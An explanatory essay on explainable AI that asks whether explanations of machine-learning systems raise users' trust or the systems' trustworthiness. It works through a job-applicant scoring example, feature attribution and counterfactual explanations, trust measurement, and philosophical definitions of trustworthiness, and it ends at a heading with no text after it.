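# Explainability requirements and trust: when intelligent systems must explain themselves, and whether explanations raise trust or trustworthiness

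## What explanation, trust and trustworthiness mean here

Employers, banks and hospitals use software that rates job applicants, scores borrowers or advises doctors. Much of this software uses machine learning, in which a program derives a statistical model from past cases and applies it to new ones. Such a model can be so complex that not even its developers can tell from it why a particular person got a particular result. Researchers call this kind of model a black box, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for describing what such models do. Legislators, standards bodies and customers have begun to demand explanations. An explainability requirement is a demand, in a law, standard or specification, that a system be explainable to someone about something.

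The usual argument for explanations is that people will trust a system if they can understand it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, report that many XAI studies explicitly or implicitly make this assumption, known as the explainability-trust hypothesis. The survey also criticizes some of this literature for using "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. The two are different, and much of the dispute over explanations is about which one an explanation should serve.

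### A system that scores job applicants

Suppose an insurance company advertises a post for a clerk. Software gives each applicant a suitability score between 0 and 100 based on their CV. A recruiter sees the CV and the score and decides whom to invite. One rejected applicant asks why. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a psychological study of nearly this situation, and several details below come from the study's materials.

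The system's stakeholders include the recruiter who uses it, the applicant affected by the result, the developers who built it, the company that deployed it and perhaps a regulator. An explanation is information that helps a particular kind of person understand some aspect of a system in a given situation, so information that explains the score to a developer may not explain it to the applicant.

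### Kinds of explanation

Hunsicker and colleagues gave half of their participants a bar chart with each score, showing how far each of five features of the CV (work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills, English) had pushed the score down or up, on a scale from −2 to +2. This kind of explanation is called feature attribution. A recruiter can check such a chart against the CV. In one of the study's charts, the final grade lowered the score sharply and English also lowered it, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV had a reason to doubt the score.

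A little arithmetic makes the other kinds easier to see. Suppose the system used only two features and computed

score = 30 + 6 × (years of experience) + 4 × (level of English),

with English running from 0 to 5 and an invitation for everyone who reaches 60. The rejected applicant has two years' experience and English at level 3, so he scores 30 + 12 + 12 = 54. The average applicant has four years' experience and the same English, and scores 66. A feature attribution that takes this average as its baseline puts all twelve missing points down to experience and none to English.

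A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different result. A third year of experience would have brought the applicant to exactly 60, and English at level 5 would have brought him to 62. Both statements are true, so whoever writes the explanation has to choose one or give both. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) groups counterfactuals with explanations called anchors, which describe changes that would have made no difference. For instance, with two years' experience, the applicant stays below the cut-off at any level of English up to 4.

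The company could also give him an example-based explanation by showing him earlier applicants with similar CVs who got similar scores. Haag classes this as an explanation of the whole model, while Visser and colleagues list it among explanations of single outputs, and past cases can plausibly serve for either. The difference between these two kinds of explanation matters more than which one examples belong to. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this applicant's 54. A global explanation describes the general logic by which the model arrives at all its outputs, which in the toy case is the formula. The applicant's question calls for a local explanation, while a regulator who wants to know whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage needs a global one.

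The two-feature formula is interpretable by design: anyone who can multiply can read it, so it needs no separate explanation. A black box needs a post-hoc explanation, which a further procedure produces once the model is finished. One such procedure changes entries in a CV, for example by shortening the work experience or raising the grade, then runs the model again and records how far the score moves. It works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, whereas some other procedures work only on a certain family of models. A post-hoc explanation is a description of the model, so it can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Somebody has to check the faithfulness of a post-hoc bar chart, but the question hardly arises for the formula.

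Visser and colleagues use the word "explanation" more broadly, to mean any descriptive information about a model and its outputs. This includes a note that the system's confidence in a score is only 60 per cent, or a description of the data the model learned from.

### Trust and what people confuse with it

Much research on trust in software uses a definition from a paper about people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", which means having something to lose. This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, and it doesn't depend on being able to watch or control them. A recruiter who trusts the scoring system accepts the risk that it will lead her to make a bad hire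 or miss a good one, because she expects that it won't.

Mayer and colleagues trace that willingness to three beliefs about the other party: that it can do the thing in question (ability), that it means well by the person who trusts it (benevolence), and that it keeps to principles which that person accepts (integrity). Together these beliefs make up perceived trustworthiness, which is distinct from trust. Two recruiters may think equally well of the system and still differ in how willing they are to depend on it, since some people are readier to trust than others. Finding the other party predictable is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His employees can predict him perfectly, but they keep their bad news to themselves. Similarly, a recruiter may know that the system marks down every applicant over fifty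 and refuse to depend on it for that reason.

This definition does not fit software perfectly, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party that seems to act of its own will. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather, they write, but does not trust it. A scoring program has no goodwill towards anyone, so Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, find that benevolence and integrity apply less well to machines than ability does. Many researchers instead use three criteria that the automation specialists Lee and See proposed in 2004: how well the system performs, whether its methods suit the task, and what its makers built it to do.

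Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the recruiter follows the score, shifts her own rating towards it, or ignores it. Mayer and colleagues distinguish such behaviour from trust, the willingness to be vulnerable, which carries no risk until a person acts on it. In their model, she acts only if her trust exceeds the risk she sees in the situation. So a recruiter may trust the system and still read every CV herself when the vacancy is for head of finance. She may also follow a system she doubts if she has three hundred CVs to sort by evening, or a manager who expects her to go by the scores. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise points out that a person may have to rely on a system she trusts little. Following a system when it is wrong is overreliance. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

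Beliefs, willingness and behaviour belong to the recruiter, while trustworthiness is the property of the system that makes trust in it warranted. Scholars dispute the exact definition. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) make it depend partly on the standards of the person who trusts. A diagnostic system's accuracy is a fact about the system, but whether being right in 85 per cent of cases is good enough depends on the user, because a novice might do worse alone and an expert better. A system may also serve some people better than others. If a hiring system scored applicants with domestic diplomas accurately but misjudged those with foreign ones, an applicant from each group would have different grounds for trusting it, even if their standards were identical.

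The recruiter's trust may not match the system's trustworthiness. Suppose the model learned from ten years of decisions in which managers passed over people with career breaks, and now marks such people down. Nothing alerts the recruiter to this. The scores mostly match her own impressions, the interface looks professional and a colleague speaks well of the system, so she believes it is competent, trusts it and follows it. Suppose instead that the company buys a sound system, which its developers have tested on every group of applicants. In the first week it gives a low score to someone who turns out to be excellent, so the recruiter disregards every score from then on.

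Schlicker and colleagues use cues to account for such mismatches. People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as a brand name, an accuracy figure or a colleague's opinion. For the inference to succeed, a cue has to be relevant to trustworthiness and available, and the person has to notice it and give it the right weight. Error rates for applicants with career breaks would be highly relevant, but the vendor may not publish them, or may put them behind a link that no recruiter opens. A recruiter who does open it may misread the figures. An explanation is also a cue. A bar chart can change what the recruiter believes about the system without changing the system, and whether her belief becomes more accurate depends on the chart and on how she reads it.

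### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust and perceived trustworthiness are states of mind, so researchers mostly measure them by asking people. After each applicant, Hunsicker and colleagues asked participants, "How much do you trust the algorithm?", with five possible answers. To measure perceived competence, they had participants agree or disagree with statements such as "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions." According to Kohn and colleagues, the most used established scale is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which has twelve items. Some items concern distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive, and researchers often reverse the answers to these and add all the items into a single score. Visser and colleagues object that trust and distrust may be separate attitudes, since a recruiter can expect good things of the system and be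 wary of it at the same time.

Kohn and colleagues found that home-made questions are even more common, and that researchers often ask only one. Nobody has tested whether most of these questions measure trust, and results from different wordings are hard to compare. A single general question also leaves unanswered the one Mayer and colleagues thought essential, "trust them to do what?" The recruiter may trust the system to weed out applicants without the required diploma but not to rank the finalists.

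Researchers measure reliance by what people do. Suppose a recruiter judges twenty applicants, first alone and then again after seeing whether the system recommends an invitation. At first she agrees with the system on fourteen and disagrees on six. After seeing the recommendations, she changes her mind on three of the six. Her agreement rate is now 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. Her switch rate, the measure used in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), counts only the cases of initial disagreement, so it is 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent. A second recruiter who agreed with the system on seventeen applicants from the start and never changed her mind also has an agreement rate of 85 per cent, but her switch rate is zero. Raees and Papangelis therefore consider agreement a poor measure on its own, because it does not show how the advice affected the decision.

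When the recruiter gives a number instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure reliance by the distance between her rating and the system's score, as Hunsicker and colleagues did. If the system returns 40 and she enters 55, the deviation is 15, and a smaller deviation counts as more reliance. Other studies record whether people hand a task over to the system or how often they double-check it. Unlike all of these, measures of appropriate reliance also depend on whether the system was right.

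Judging whether a system is trustworthy requires examining the system itself. If it scores applicants, testers can check its scores against applicants whose suitability they already know, or compare its errors across groups. These tests show only part of its behavior, because testers can never try it on every applicant it will assess.

A recruiter can score high on a trust questionnaire and still have a low switch rate. The questionnaire measures her willingness, but the stakes, her workload and her manager's expectations also affect whether she acts on it. People cannot always gauge their own attitudes, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) adds that they misremember them. Many scales also mix items about trust as an attitude with items about trust as an intention, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026). Finally, an answer given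 after twenty applicants sums up an impression of the system, while each decision concerns one CV, so a recruiter who trusts the system in general may well overrule it on a career path she knows first-hand.

Inferring attitudes from behaviour is no safer. Two recruiters may both follow a system's score even though one thinks highly of the system and the other thinks very little of it. Widespread use is not a sign of quality either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against mistaking observed dependence for trustworthiness. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) notes that questionnaire answers and behaviour corresponded closely in some studies that measured both, but diverged in others. Visser and colleagues therefore recommend collecting both. A researcher could then identify, for example, a person who says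 they trust the system whatever the stakes but acts on that trust only when little can go wrong.

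## The view that explanations raise trust

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) named the explainability-trust hypothesis in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. They state it as the claim that explainability is "a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder". The hypothesis concerns only trust, not reliance or trustworthiness. Kästner and colleagues doubt it, but they document how widely other researchers hold it, and the idea is decades older than the name.

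### From expert systems to machine learning

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to problems in fields such as medicine and geology. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), people soon saw that these systems needed explanations because developers had to test them and users had to trust them. One of the best-known was MYCIN, a medical program that recommended antibiotics. A doctor could ask why it had not reached some other conclusion, and it would reply with its if-then rules translated into English. XPLAIN, a program for drug therapy, could ask for a patient's calcium level and, if the doctor asked why, reply that it was checking for sensitivity to the drug before starting treatment.

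*Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), recounts that the builders had noticed doctors ignoring advice that came without a rationale. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed doctors because they believed the future of such consultation programs depended on understanding doctors' needs better. Mueller and colleagues repeat a ranking, from the same period, of fifteen abilities a diagnostic system might have. Explaining its decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. Perhaps doctors felt they could catch the odd mistake if they saw the reasoning. But the ranking shows what people wanted from these systems, not whether getting an explanation made them trust a system more. *The computer and clinical decision support* (1990) described explanatory power as a major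 attraction of the expert systems that dominated the field.

Research on explanation then mostly faded along with interest in expert systems. One exception was work on recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on what people with similar tastes liked. In 2000 Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl argued that explanations would make users more willing to accept such suggestions. In their first experiment, which Mueller and colleagues summarize, 78 users of the film site MovieLens saw 21 kinds of explanation for the same recommendation. The kind that made users most likely to see the film counted as the best. The second experiment divided 210 users into five groups with explanations and two without, and compared how often they decided correctly. Neither experiment measured trust, and the first judged explanations by how well they persuaded users, whether or not the film was good.

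The claim became commonplace with machine learning. Kästner and colleagues quote a dozen papers that make it outright, including one that reads "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) sorted 172 papers that discuss trust in AI by the ethical principle each connects with trust. Transparency and explainability accounted for 108 papers, and reliability and safety for only 23. Many of the 108 assumed that explanations build trust. The papers came from a review of responsible AI design, so the proportions may differ in other research.

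Policymakers adopted the idea too. The European Commission's expert group on AI made explicability one of the four principles in its 2019 ethics guidelines and described it as crucial for building and maintaining users' trust. The group's stated goal was trustworthy AI, so its guidelines combine a claim about users' attitudes with a programme for improving systems.

### How an explanation could lead to trust

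The best argument for the hypothesis has four steps. An explanation helps the recruiter understand how the system scores applicants, which lets her predict what it will do. The reasons for its scores match her own idea of how to choose a clerk. She therefore becomes willing to depend on the system. Kästner and colleagues make the core of this argument when they write that understanding a system, and finding that its explanation fits our expectations of a good decision, gives us a reason to trust it.

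The two-feature formula from the previous section is the best case for this chain. A recruiter who knows the formula can work out that someone with four years' experience and English at level 2 will score 62 and get an invitation. She would have looked at the same two features herself, and if the weights also seem sensible to her, she has good grounds to let the system sort the next hundred CVs. Any of these steps can fail when the system is a black box.

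**Understanding.** The recruiter has to be able to follow the explanation in the time she has. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, show mathematically why this can be hard even when everyone is honest and well motivated. They treat explaining as a search. The explainer knows a number of concepts, N, and the listener already shares K of them, but neither knows which. The explainer tries one concept after another until one is familiar to the listener and can serve as a bridge to the new idea. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

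N / (K + 1).

If the listener shares only one of 100 concepts, the explainer needs 50 attempts on average to find it. The average falls to 20 attempts with four shared concepts and to 10 with nine. Each attempt takes time, so it can be rational to give up before finding a shared concept. Truong and colleagues conclude that people may have to trust a system because nobody has managed to explain it to them, whereas the hypothesis assumes that explanation comes first and leads to trust. However, their explainer doesn't know which concepts the listener shares, while a company that writes explanations for recruiters can ask a few of them beforehand what they already know.

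A local explanation may not help the recruiter predict the next score. If she learns that the system took twelve points off one applicant's score for short experience, she still does not know how it treats a career break. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a global explanation may help users make sense of local ones. Prediction is also not enough for trust, since employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news and still not trust that boss.

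**Agreement with the reasons.** The recruiter also has to see why the system's reasons are good ones. One of MYCIN's rules was that an infection in a patient living in California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. A doctor who read the rule knew what the program would conclude about such a patient. But the program held no information about why living there mattered, so it could not explain the connection to a doctor who had never heard of the local fungus. Swartout and Moore, two critics of these early systems, called it a myth that replaying a program's steps amounts to an explanation.

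An explanation lowers trust if the reasons it reveals turn out to be bad. A recruiter who discovers that the system marks people down for career breaks should trust it less, and Kästner and colleagues list discovering a fault among the obvious reasons why explanations may fail to raise trust. The effect depends on the recruiter's own standards. If she also thinks poorly of career breaks, the explanation will reassure her. A false explanation can reassure her too, because a bar chart that misdescribes the model may still show reasons she likes.

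Some people trust automated systems highly from the start, and Kästner and colleagues point out that an explanation cannot raise trust that is already at its maximum. Transparency also gives people more control and so reduces their need for trust, a point Duenser and Douglas take from the ethicist Reinhardt. A recruiter who can check each score against the CV takes less risk when she uses the system, so she may use it more often without trusting it more.

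### Respect, and whether anyone uses the system

Explanations might also raise the trust of people who understand little of them. A company that gives someone reasons treats them as a person who can weigh those reasons and object to them. It also exposes itself to contradiction, which a company with something to hide would rather avoid. A rejected applicant may therefore take an explanation as a sign of respect and good faith. Such trust is mainly in the company, and Duenser and Douglas stress that people who depend on a technology also trust, or distrust, its supplier.

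This works only if the applicant believes the company is sincere. Duenser and Douglas note that when rules govern someone's conduct, others may attribute good behaviour to the rules and think no better of the person. By the same logic, an explanation required by law is weaker evidence of good faith than one the company volunteers, so a legal duty to explain may weaken the signal it was partly meant to send. Explanations can also be uninformative. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a medical system justified by the claim that the country's best physicians contributed to it. That may persuade a doctor to adopt the system, but the doctor learns nothing from it about the system's strengths and limits.

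A more practical argument is that people don't use unexplained systems. The manager who wants to buy the hiring system has to persuade the executives who approve it, and later perhaps a regulator. She can show that a simple statistical model is reasonable and fair, as Mueller and colleagues observe, but she can offer much less evidence for a neural network.

MYCIN is awkward evidence for this argument because it could explain itself but never went into practical use. Mueller and colleagues attribute this mainly to circumstances: hospitals had no patient databases, so doctors had to type in the data by hand, the wards had no computer terminals, and a consultation took twenty minutes. Explanations may have been necessary for doctors to accept the program, but they could not make up for how long it took to use.

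### Bold and hedged versions

Kästner and colleagues quote some writers who say that explanations increase trust, and others who say, more cautiously, that explanations help people reach an appropriate level of trust, or "moderate trust to an appropriate level". Suppose a company tries out two hiring systems, one sound and one that wrongly marks down applicants for career breaks, and gives recruiters explanations for both. If the first claim is right, trust should rise in both systems. If the second is right, trust should rise in the sound system, if it was too low, and fall in the faulty one. Researchers cannot distinguish the two claims by studying only a sound system, or by taking a single average over both systems.

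Which version people favour depends partly on their goals. A vendor may just want more customers to use the product, whereas Kästner and colleagues suggest that legislators mostly want reliable technology to get the trust it merits.

The best-known project built on the hedged version was the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to help users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage a new generation of AI systems. Mueller and colleagues, who wrote their review for the programme, accept persuasion as a purpose of explanations, but only when it results from the user understanding how the system works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. They therefore recommend testing whether people can predict what the system will decide, and measuring how well the person and the machine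 perform together. A higher trust rating would count for little by that standard unless users also knew when the system was likely to be wrong.

### Camouflaged soldiers and an aid that makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) shows how much the bold and hedged versions of this view can differ. It reports three studies with a total of 219 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Participants judged whether each of 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, contained a camouflaged soldier. A simulated "contrast detector" helped by giving its own verdict. The instructions described how the detector worked and warned that it was not always right. Participants rated their trust in it, and their confidence in it and in themselves, before and after viewing the slides.

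In the second study, the researchers had one version of the aid make half as many errors as participants in the first study had made, and another make twice as many. A bar graph tracked the error rates of the aid and the participant. Some participants saw the aid's verdict only after reaching their own. In the third study, participants saw the aid's cumulative record after the first 100 slides. The researchers also told some participants why the aid might err, for instance because the shading from a tree can look like a person.

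Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid and relied more on themselves, although following it would have served them better. However, participants who knew why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more.

Dzindolet and colleagues report that trust and reliance rose even when the trust was unwarranted. The explanation itself suggests why, since tree shading can fool both the better and the worse aid. A participant who learns about it knows one cause of the errors but not how often they occur, which she needs to know before she depends on the aid. If an unaided person misjudged 40 of the 200 slides, for example, the better aid would misjudge 20 and the worse aid 80, so always following the better one would halve the person's errors and always following the worse one would double them. The explanation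 may simply have made the mistakes seem forgivable, since a person could also confuse a tree's shadow with a soldier.

The result supports the bold version under particular conditions. People who had high expectations of the system and then saw it make errors trusted it more if they had a reason for the errors. This suggests that explanations can preserve or repair trust, but not that they raise trust in a system nobody has yet seen fail. Later experiments on reported trust have had mixed results. The study is also a warning for the hedged version. A recruiter who has just seen the hiring system reject an excellent applicant might learn that it has trouble reading foreign diplomas. She could then check those applicants herself, or she could decide that the mistake was understandable and go back to following every score.

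## The view that explanations make a system trustworthy, whether or not trust rises

An explanation may be worth having even if it doesn't make anyone trust the system more. Kästner and colleagues reject the explainability-trust hypothesis as a general rule, because several experiments found that explanations left trust unchanged or lowered it. They still want developers to build explainable systems, because they argue that an explanation can give people good grounds for depending on a system. They count having such grounds as part of the system's trustworthiness.

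### A definition with two conditions

Kästner and colleagues define trustworthiness for a particular person in a particular situation. A system S is trustworthy to stakeholder H in context C if and only if both of these hold:

(a) S works properly in C, and

(b) H would be justified in believing (a) if H came to believe it.

Condition (a) concerns both the system and its use. Software that works properly for choosing clerks may not work properly for choosing a head of finance. Meeting the written specification may not be enough either. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a hiring system, which must be just and fair even if nobody listed fairness among its requirements.

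Condition (b) doesn't require the recruiter to believe that the system works, but if she did believe it, her belief would have to be justified. A system can therefore be trustworthy to someone who doesn't trust it. Kästner and colleagues describe an elderly driver who knows that his navigation system is reliable but doesn't trust it because he is suspicious of new technology. They use an "internalist" notion of justification, on which a belief is justified by reasons that the believer has access to, so an explanation that stays in the vendor's files can't justify the recruiter's belief.

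A case from Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, shows why good grounds for trusting someone are not enough to make them trustworthy. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients probably had decent grounds for thinking her competent, since patients don't normally expect a practising psychiatrist to have forged her degree. If so, they met condition (b), but she was still not trustworthy because she failed condition (a).

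### The developer, the recruiter and the applicant

Suppose the software that scores applicants is a black box and works properly for clerks. Its developer knows what data it was trained on and has measured its errors on every group of applicants. She would be justified in believing that it works, so it is trustworthy to her even without explanations of its scores.

The recruiter sees a score, a professional-looking interface and a colleague who likes the product. If she came to believe that the system works properly, she would be right only by luck, so the same system is not yet trustworthy to her. In a similar medical example from Kästner and colleagues, a new cancer-detection system is trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to his friend, an oncologist who has no insight into it.

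An explanation can supply what is missing here. The company tells the recruiter which features the model uses and how much each one counts, and it adds a bar chart to every score. She compares the charts with several dozen CVs and finds that they match and that the reasons relate to clerical work. She now has her own grounds for trusting the system, but they are incomplete. If none of those applicants had a career break, she cannot learn from the charts how the system treats one. The charts also don't show whether applicants with high scores turn out to be good clerks.

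The applicant has even less information, only a rejection and a score of 54. If he gets a counterfactual explanation, he learns that one more year of experience would have earned him an invitation, which gives him a reason to think his result depended on something relevant to the job. But a hiring system works properly only if it is fair to everyone, and he cannot infer that from his own case. He would need a global explanation or a credible comparison of error rates across groups. Kästner and colleagues do not specify which explanations are sufficient, and they expect the answer to differ between people and situations.

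An explanation can help with condition (b) but does not directly help with condition (a). A recruiter who learns from an explanation that the system marks people down for career breaks benefits from knowing this, but the system becomes more trustworthy only if the developer acts on what the explanation revealed. Visser and colleagues observe that researchers who tie explanations to increased trust consider only how explanations show that an output is right, and neglect how they expose wrong ones.

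### Three reasons for putting trustworthiness first

Ideally, a system would be trustworthy and people would also trust it. Kästner and colleagues give a practical, a moral and a long-term reason for working on trustworthiness first.

The practical reason to aim for trustworthiness rather than trust is that designers have more control over it. Making a system work properly is already their main task, and they can include with the product grounds for believing that it works. Trust also depends on advertising, people's experience with similar systems and their friends' opinions, most of which designers cannot influence. Kästner and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on trustworthiness, where their effort has more effect.

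Designers can raise trust by other means more easily than this implies. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that people trust automation more when it seems human, and a developer can make any system seem human, however badly it performs. Designers cannot easily bring trust to the level that the system merits. A vendor who only wants more customers might reasonably conclude that giving a system a friendly voice costs less than making it fair. So the practical reason is persuasive only to someone who already cares whether trust is merited.

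Kästner and colleagues also give a moral reason, arguing that a trustworthy system would be much less likely to do wrong, whether or not anyone trusted it. If designers neglect trustworthiness, people either eventually stop trusting the system or go on trusting it by mistake, which can be disastrous. They imagine, for example, a judge who relies on a racist system for assessing defendants.

An invented example can test this. Suppose a recruiter working alone misjudges 200 of 1,000 applicants, while a sound system misjudges 100 and a faulty one 300. She makes the system's errors if she follows it and 200 errors if she ignores it. The sound system is therefore never worse than the faulty one, and it is better whenever she follows it. But this comparison assumes that she trusts both systems equally. A mediocre system that misjudges 150 applicants, but that everybody likes and follows, leads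 to fewer errors than a sound system that nobody uses, because recruiters who ignore the sound system still make 200. Kästner and colleagues allow for this by claiming only that trustworthiness should "often" take priority.

The moral reason also supports condition (a) much more than condition (b). The harm in the courtroom comes from a system that doesn't work properly. If the judge had trusted a fair system for no good reason, the defendants would have been just as well off. Grounds matter morally because the judge doesn't know in advance whether the system is fair, and without them he would be right to trust it only by luck.

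The third reason is that trust won by persuasion may not last. People tend to trust a system according to their experience with it, so they are likely to lose trust based on marketing when the system fails. If a system is trustworthy, people can adjust their expectations to what it can do, so it disappoints them less often and they may come to trust it more over time.

People can adjust their trust in response to a system's failures only if they notice them. A driver finds out at once when the navigation system sends her down a dead end. A recruiter finds out about bad hires but hardly ever learns that someone she rejected would have been excellent. Trust in a system that passes over good applicants with career breaks could therefore last for decades. People can also lose trust in a sound system, as they did with the reliable aid in the camouflage experiments of Dzindolet and colleagues.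 Schlicker and colleagues add that people give more weight to early errors than to later ones, and that a few personal experiences seem to influence laypeople more than the results of large-scale testing.

### A claim about justification

Kästner and colleagues argue that explanations are likely to contribute to trustworthiness, because accurate explanations can help people understand a system, and understanding it often helps them to be justified in their beliefs about how well it works. They call this a theoretical point, not an empirical one. Psychologists can find out whether the recruiter believes that the system works, or feels justified in believing it, but whether she would *be* justified is a question for epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge.

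An experiment in which explanations fail to raise trust is therefore not evidence against this view. But the argument assumes that the explanation is accurate and that the person understands it, and experiments testing those assumptions could provide such evidence. If recruiters routinely misread bar charts, or if the charts misdescribe the model, those charts justify little, even if the general argument is sound.

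The positive evidence is also thin. *How can we trust opaque systems* (2025) sets out formal criteria for robust explanations of deep learning, which produces the most opaque machine learning models. The studies it cites show that failing these criteria impairs trustworthiness, but nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting them correlates with credible results.

### Whose standards count

Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave the phrase "works properly" vague, for later research to make precise. This weakens both conditions, because nobody can judge whether the recruiter is justified in believing the system works properly without knowing what that means. One defence is that no single definition could cover hiring, navigation and cancer detection, so people have to define the phrase for each use. But the people involved in one use may disagree. The company may think the system works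 properly if it finds good clerks quickly, while applicants also expect it to treat them fairly.

Schlicker and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2021 definition, offer a way to fill the gap with their trustworthiness assessment model. They liken each person's standards to a list of requirements, and the system's actual trustworthiness for that person is the degree to which it meets them. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob both want a system to be fair, but Alice means that it should treat everyone equally, while Bob means that those who contribute more should receive more. They may think they agree until someone asks for details.

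In the 2021 definition, people have different grounds for believing that a system works, but the standard for working properly does not vary from person to person. In the 2025 model, the standard varies too, so a system has a separate level of actual trustworthiness for each person assessing it. This makes the model easier to apply, since a researcher can ask people what their standards are. But Schlicker and colleagues note that a person who lowers their standards makes the system more trustworthy for them. Taken literally, this means that a system that discriminates against older applicants could be highly trustworthy to an employer who doesn't mind. Schlicker and colleagues reply that standards are not arbitrary, because culture, law and public debate shape them. The 2021 definition handles this case more directly, because an unfair hiring system does not work properly, whatever the employer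 thinks.

Both versions are hard to reconcile with the idea of certifying a system as trustworthy once and for all. A certificate is the same for everyone, but the system may be trustworthy to the developer and not to the applicant. Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who see a "trustworthy AI" label may assume that the system meets their own standards and not check. They recommend that labels come with a summary of the standards the certifying body applied. They also suggest an expiry date for some information, such as performance figures, because a system's accuracy can change. A program that detects viruses, for example, becomes less accurate when the virus mutates.

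Despite this objection, a certificate can help to satisfy condition (b) for anyone who has reason to rely on the inspector. An inspector can test whether a system works properly for a stated use, and a recruiter who knows that the system passed a competent inspector's test has good grounds for believing that it works. Schlicker and colleagues call such information a secondary cue, a sign of trustworthiness that comes from another person's assessment and not from the system itself. Scharowski, in a dissertation on trust in AI, treats certification labels as an alternative to the usual explanations and finds them promising for raising warranted trust. But if a certificate can do this, explanation is only one of several ways to make a system trustworthy to someone, and it may not be the best one for an applicant with no technical knowledge.

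### From grounds to trust

The assessment model also describes how grounds turn into trust, which the 2021 definition leaves open. Every item on the recruiter's list starts blank. As she picks up cues, she ticks the standards she thinks the system meets and crosses out those she thinks it fails, usually leaving some blank. She becomes willing to depend on the system once enough of the list is ticked, and how much is enough depends partly on her general readiness to trust.

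Suppose, to simplify, that her list has ten items of equal weight and that she needs six ticks to trust the system. She has ticked five and left the rest blank. An explanation then shows her how the system treats career breaks and foreign diplomas. If she likes what she sees, she has seven ticks and begins to trust the system. If she doesn't, she has five ticks and two crosses and still does not trust it, but she knows more than before. Schlicker and colleagues stress that people do not simply add up cues in real assessments, where a single striking cue can change the whole assessment.

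The model is a theory, and its parts are hard to observe because people may not be able to state their standards or name the cues they used. In *Trustworthy enough*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues applied it to a medical agent based on a large language model. Participants assessed the agent differently, mainly because of their standards, their benchmarks for trustworthiness, their naive theories about the system, how they weighed risks against benefits, and how they found and used cues. Whether third parties had helped develop and test the system also strongly influenced the assessments. These findings support the claim that the same system can look trustworthy to one person and not to another, but they do not show which person was right.

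### A false explanation of a system that works

Suppose the scoring system works properly, but the procedure that draws the bar charts is faulty. The charts attribute the scores to experience and final grade, but the model actually relies on how applicants describe their past duties, which is also a fair and accurate guide. The recruiter finds the charts' reasons sensible and has no cause to suspect an error. Given the reasons available to her, she would be justified in believing that the system works. Both conditions hold, so the system counts as trustworthy to her on the basis of a false explanation.

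Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, exclude this case by requiring trust to be warranted as well as justified, which means that the system's actual trustworthiness must cause the belief in it. If the faulty procedure would have drawn the same reassuring charts for a bad system, the recruiter's belief is true only by accident. Ferrario and Loi compare justified but unwarranted trust to the cases of the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. They consider such trust of little practical interest, but that seems too dismissive in the case of post-hoc explanations, which can misdescribe a model without anyone noticing.

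Kästner and colleagues could reply by adding accuracy to their definition, since they do write that *accurate* explanations help people understand a system. The system would then be trustworthy to the recruiter only if her grounds did not depend on a falsehood. They could also hold that the charts justify nothing until she has some reason to believe them, such as an independent test. Duenser and Douglas point out that anyone who uses an explanation has to trust the developer that it accurately represents how the system operates.

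Giving up the internalist notion of justification would weaken the argument for explanations more. According to reliabilism, a rival theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows this. False charts would then no longer justify beliefs, unless the procedure that produced the charts was generally reliable. But as Ferrario and Loi note, a reliabilist would also say that a person is justified in believing what a reliable source tells them, even if they have no beliefs about the source. The recruiter would be justified in accepting a reliable black box's scores without any explanation, and much of the argument for giving her an explanation would disappear.

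Schlicker and colleagues treat justification as a property of a person's assessment of trustworthiness rather than as part of the definition of trustworthiness. An assessment is accurate if it matches the system's actual trustworthiness, and justified if the person made appropriate use of the available cues. A recruiter may use her cues appropriately and still misjudge the system because nobody gave her the relevant one. They infer that one should be slow to blame users for misplaced trust and should first ask what information they lacked.

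### Trust as not checking

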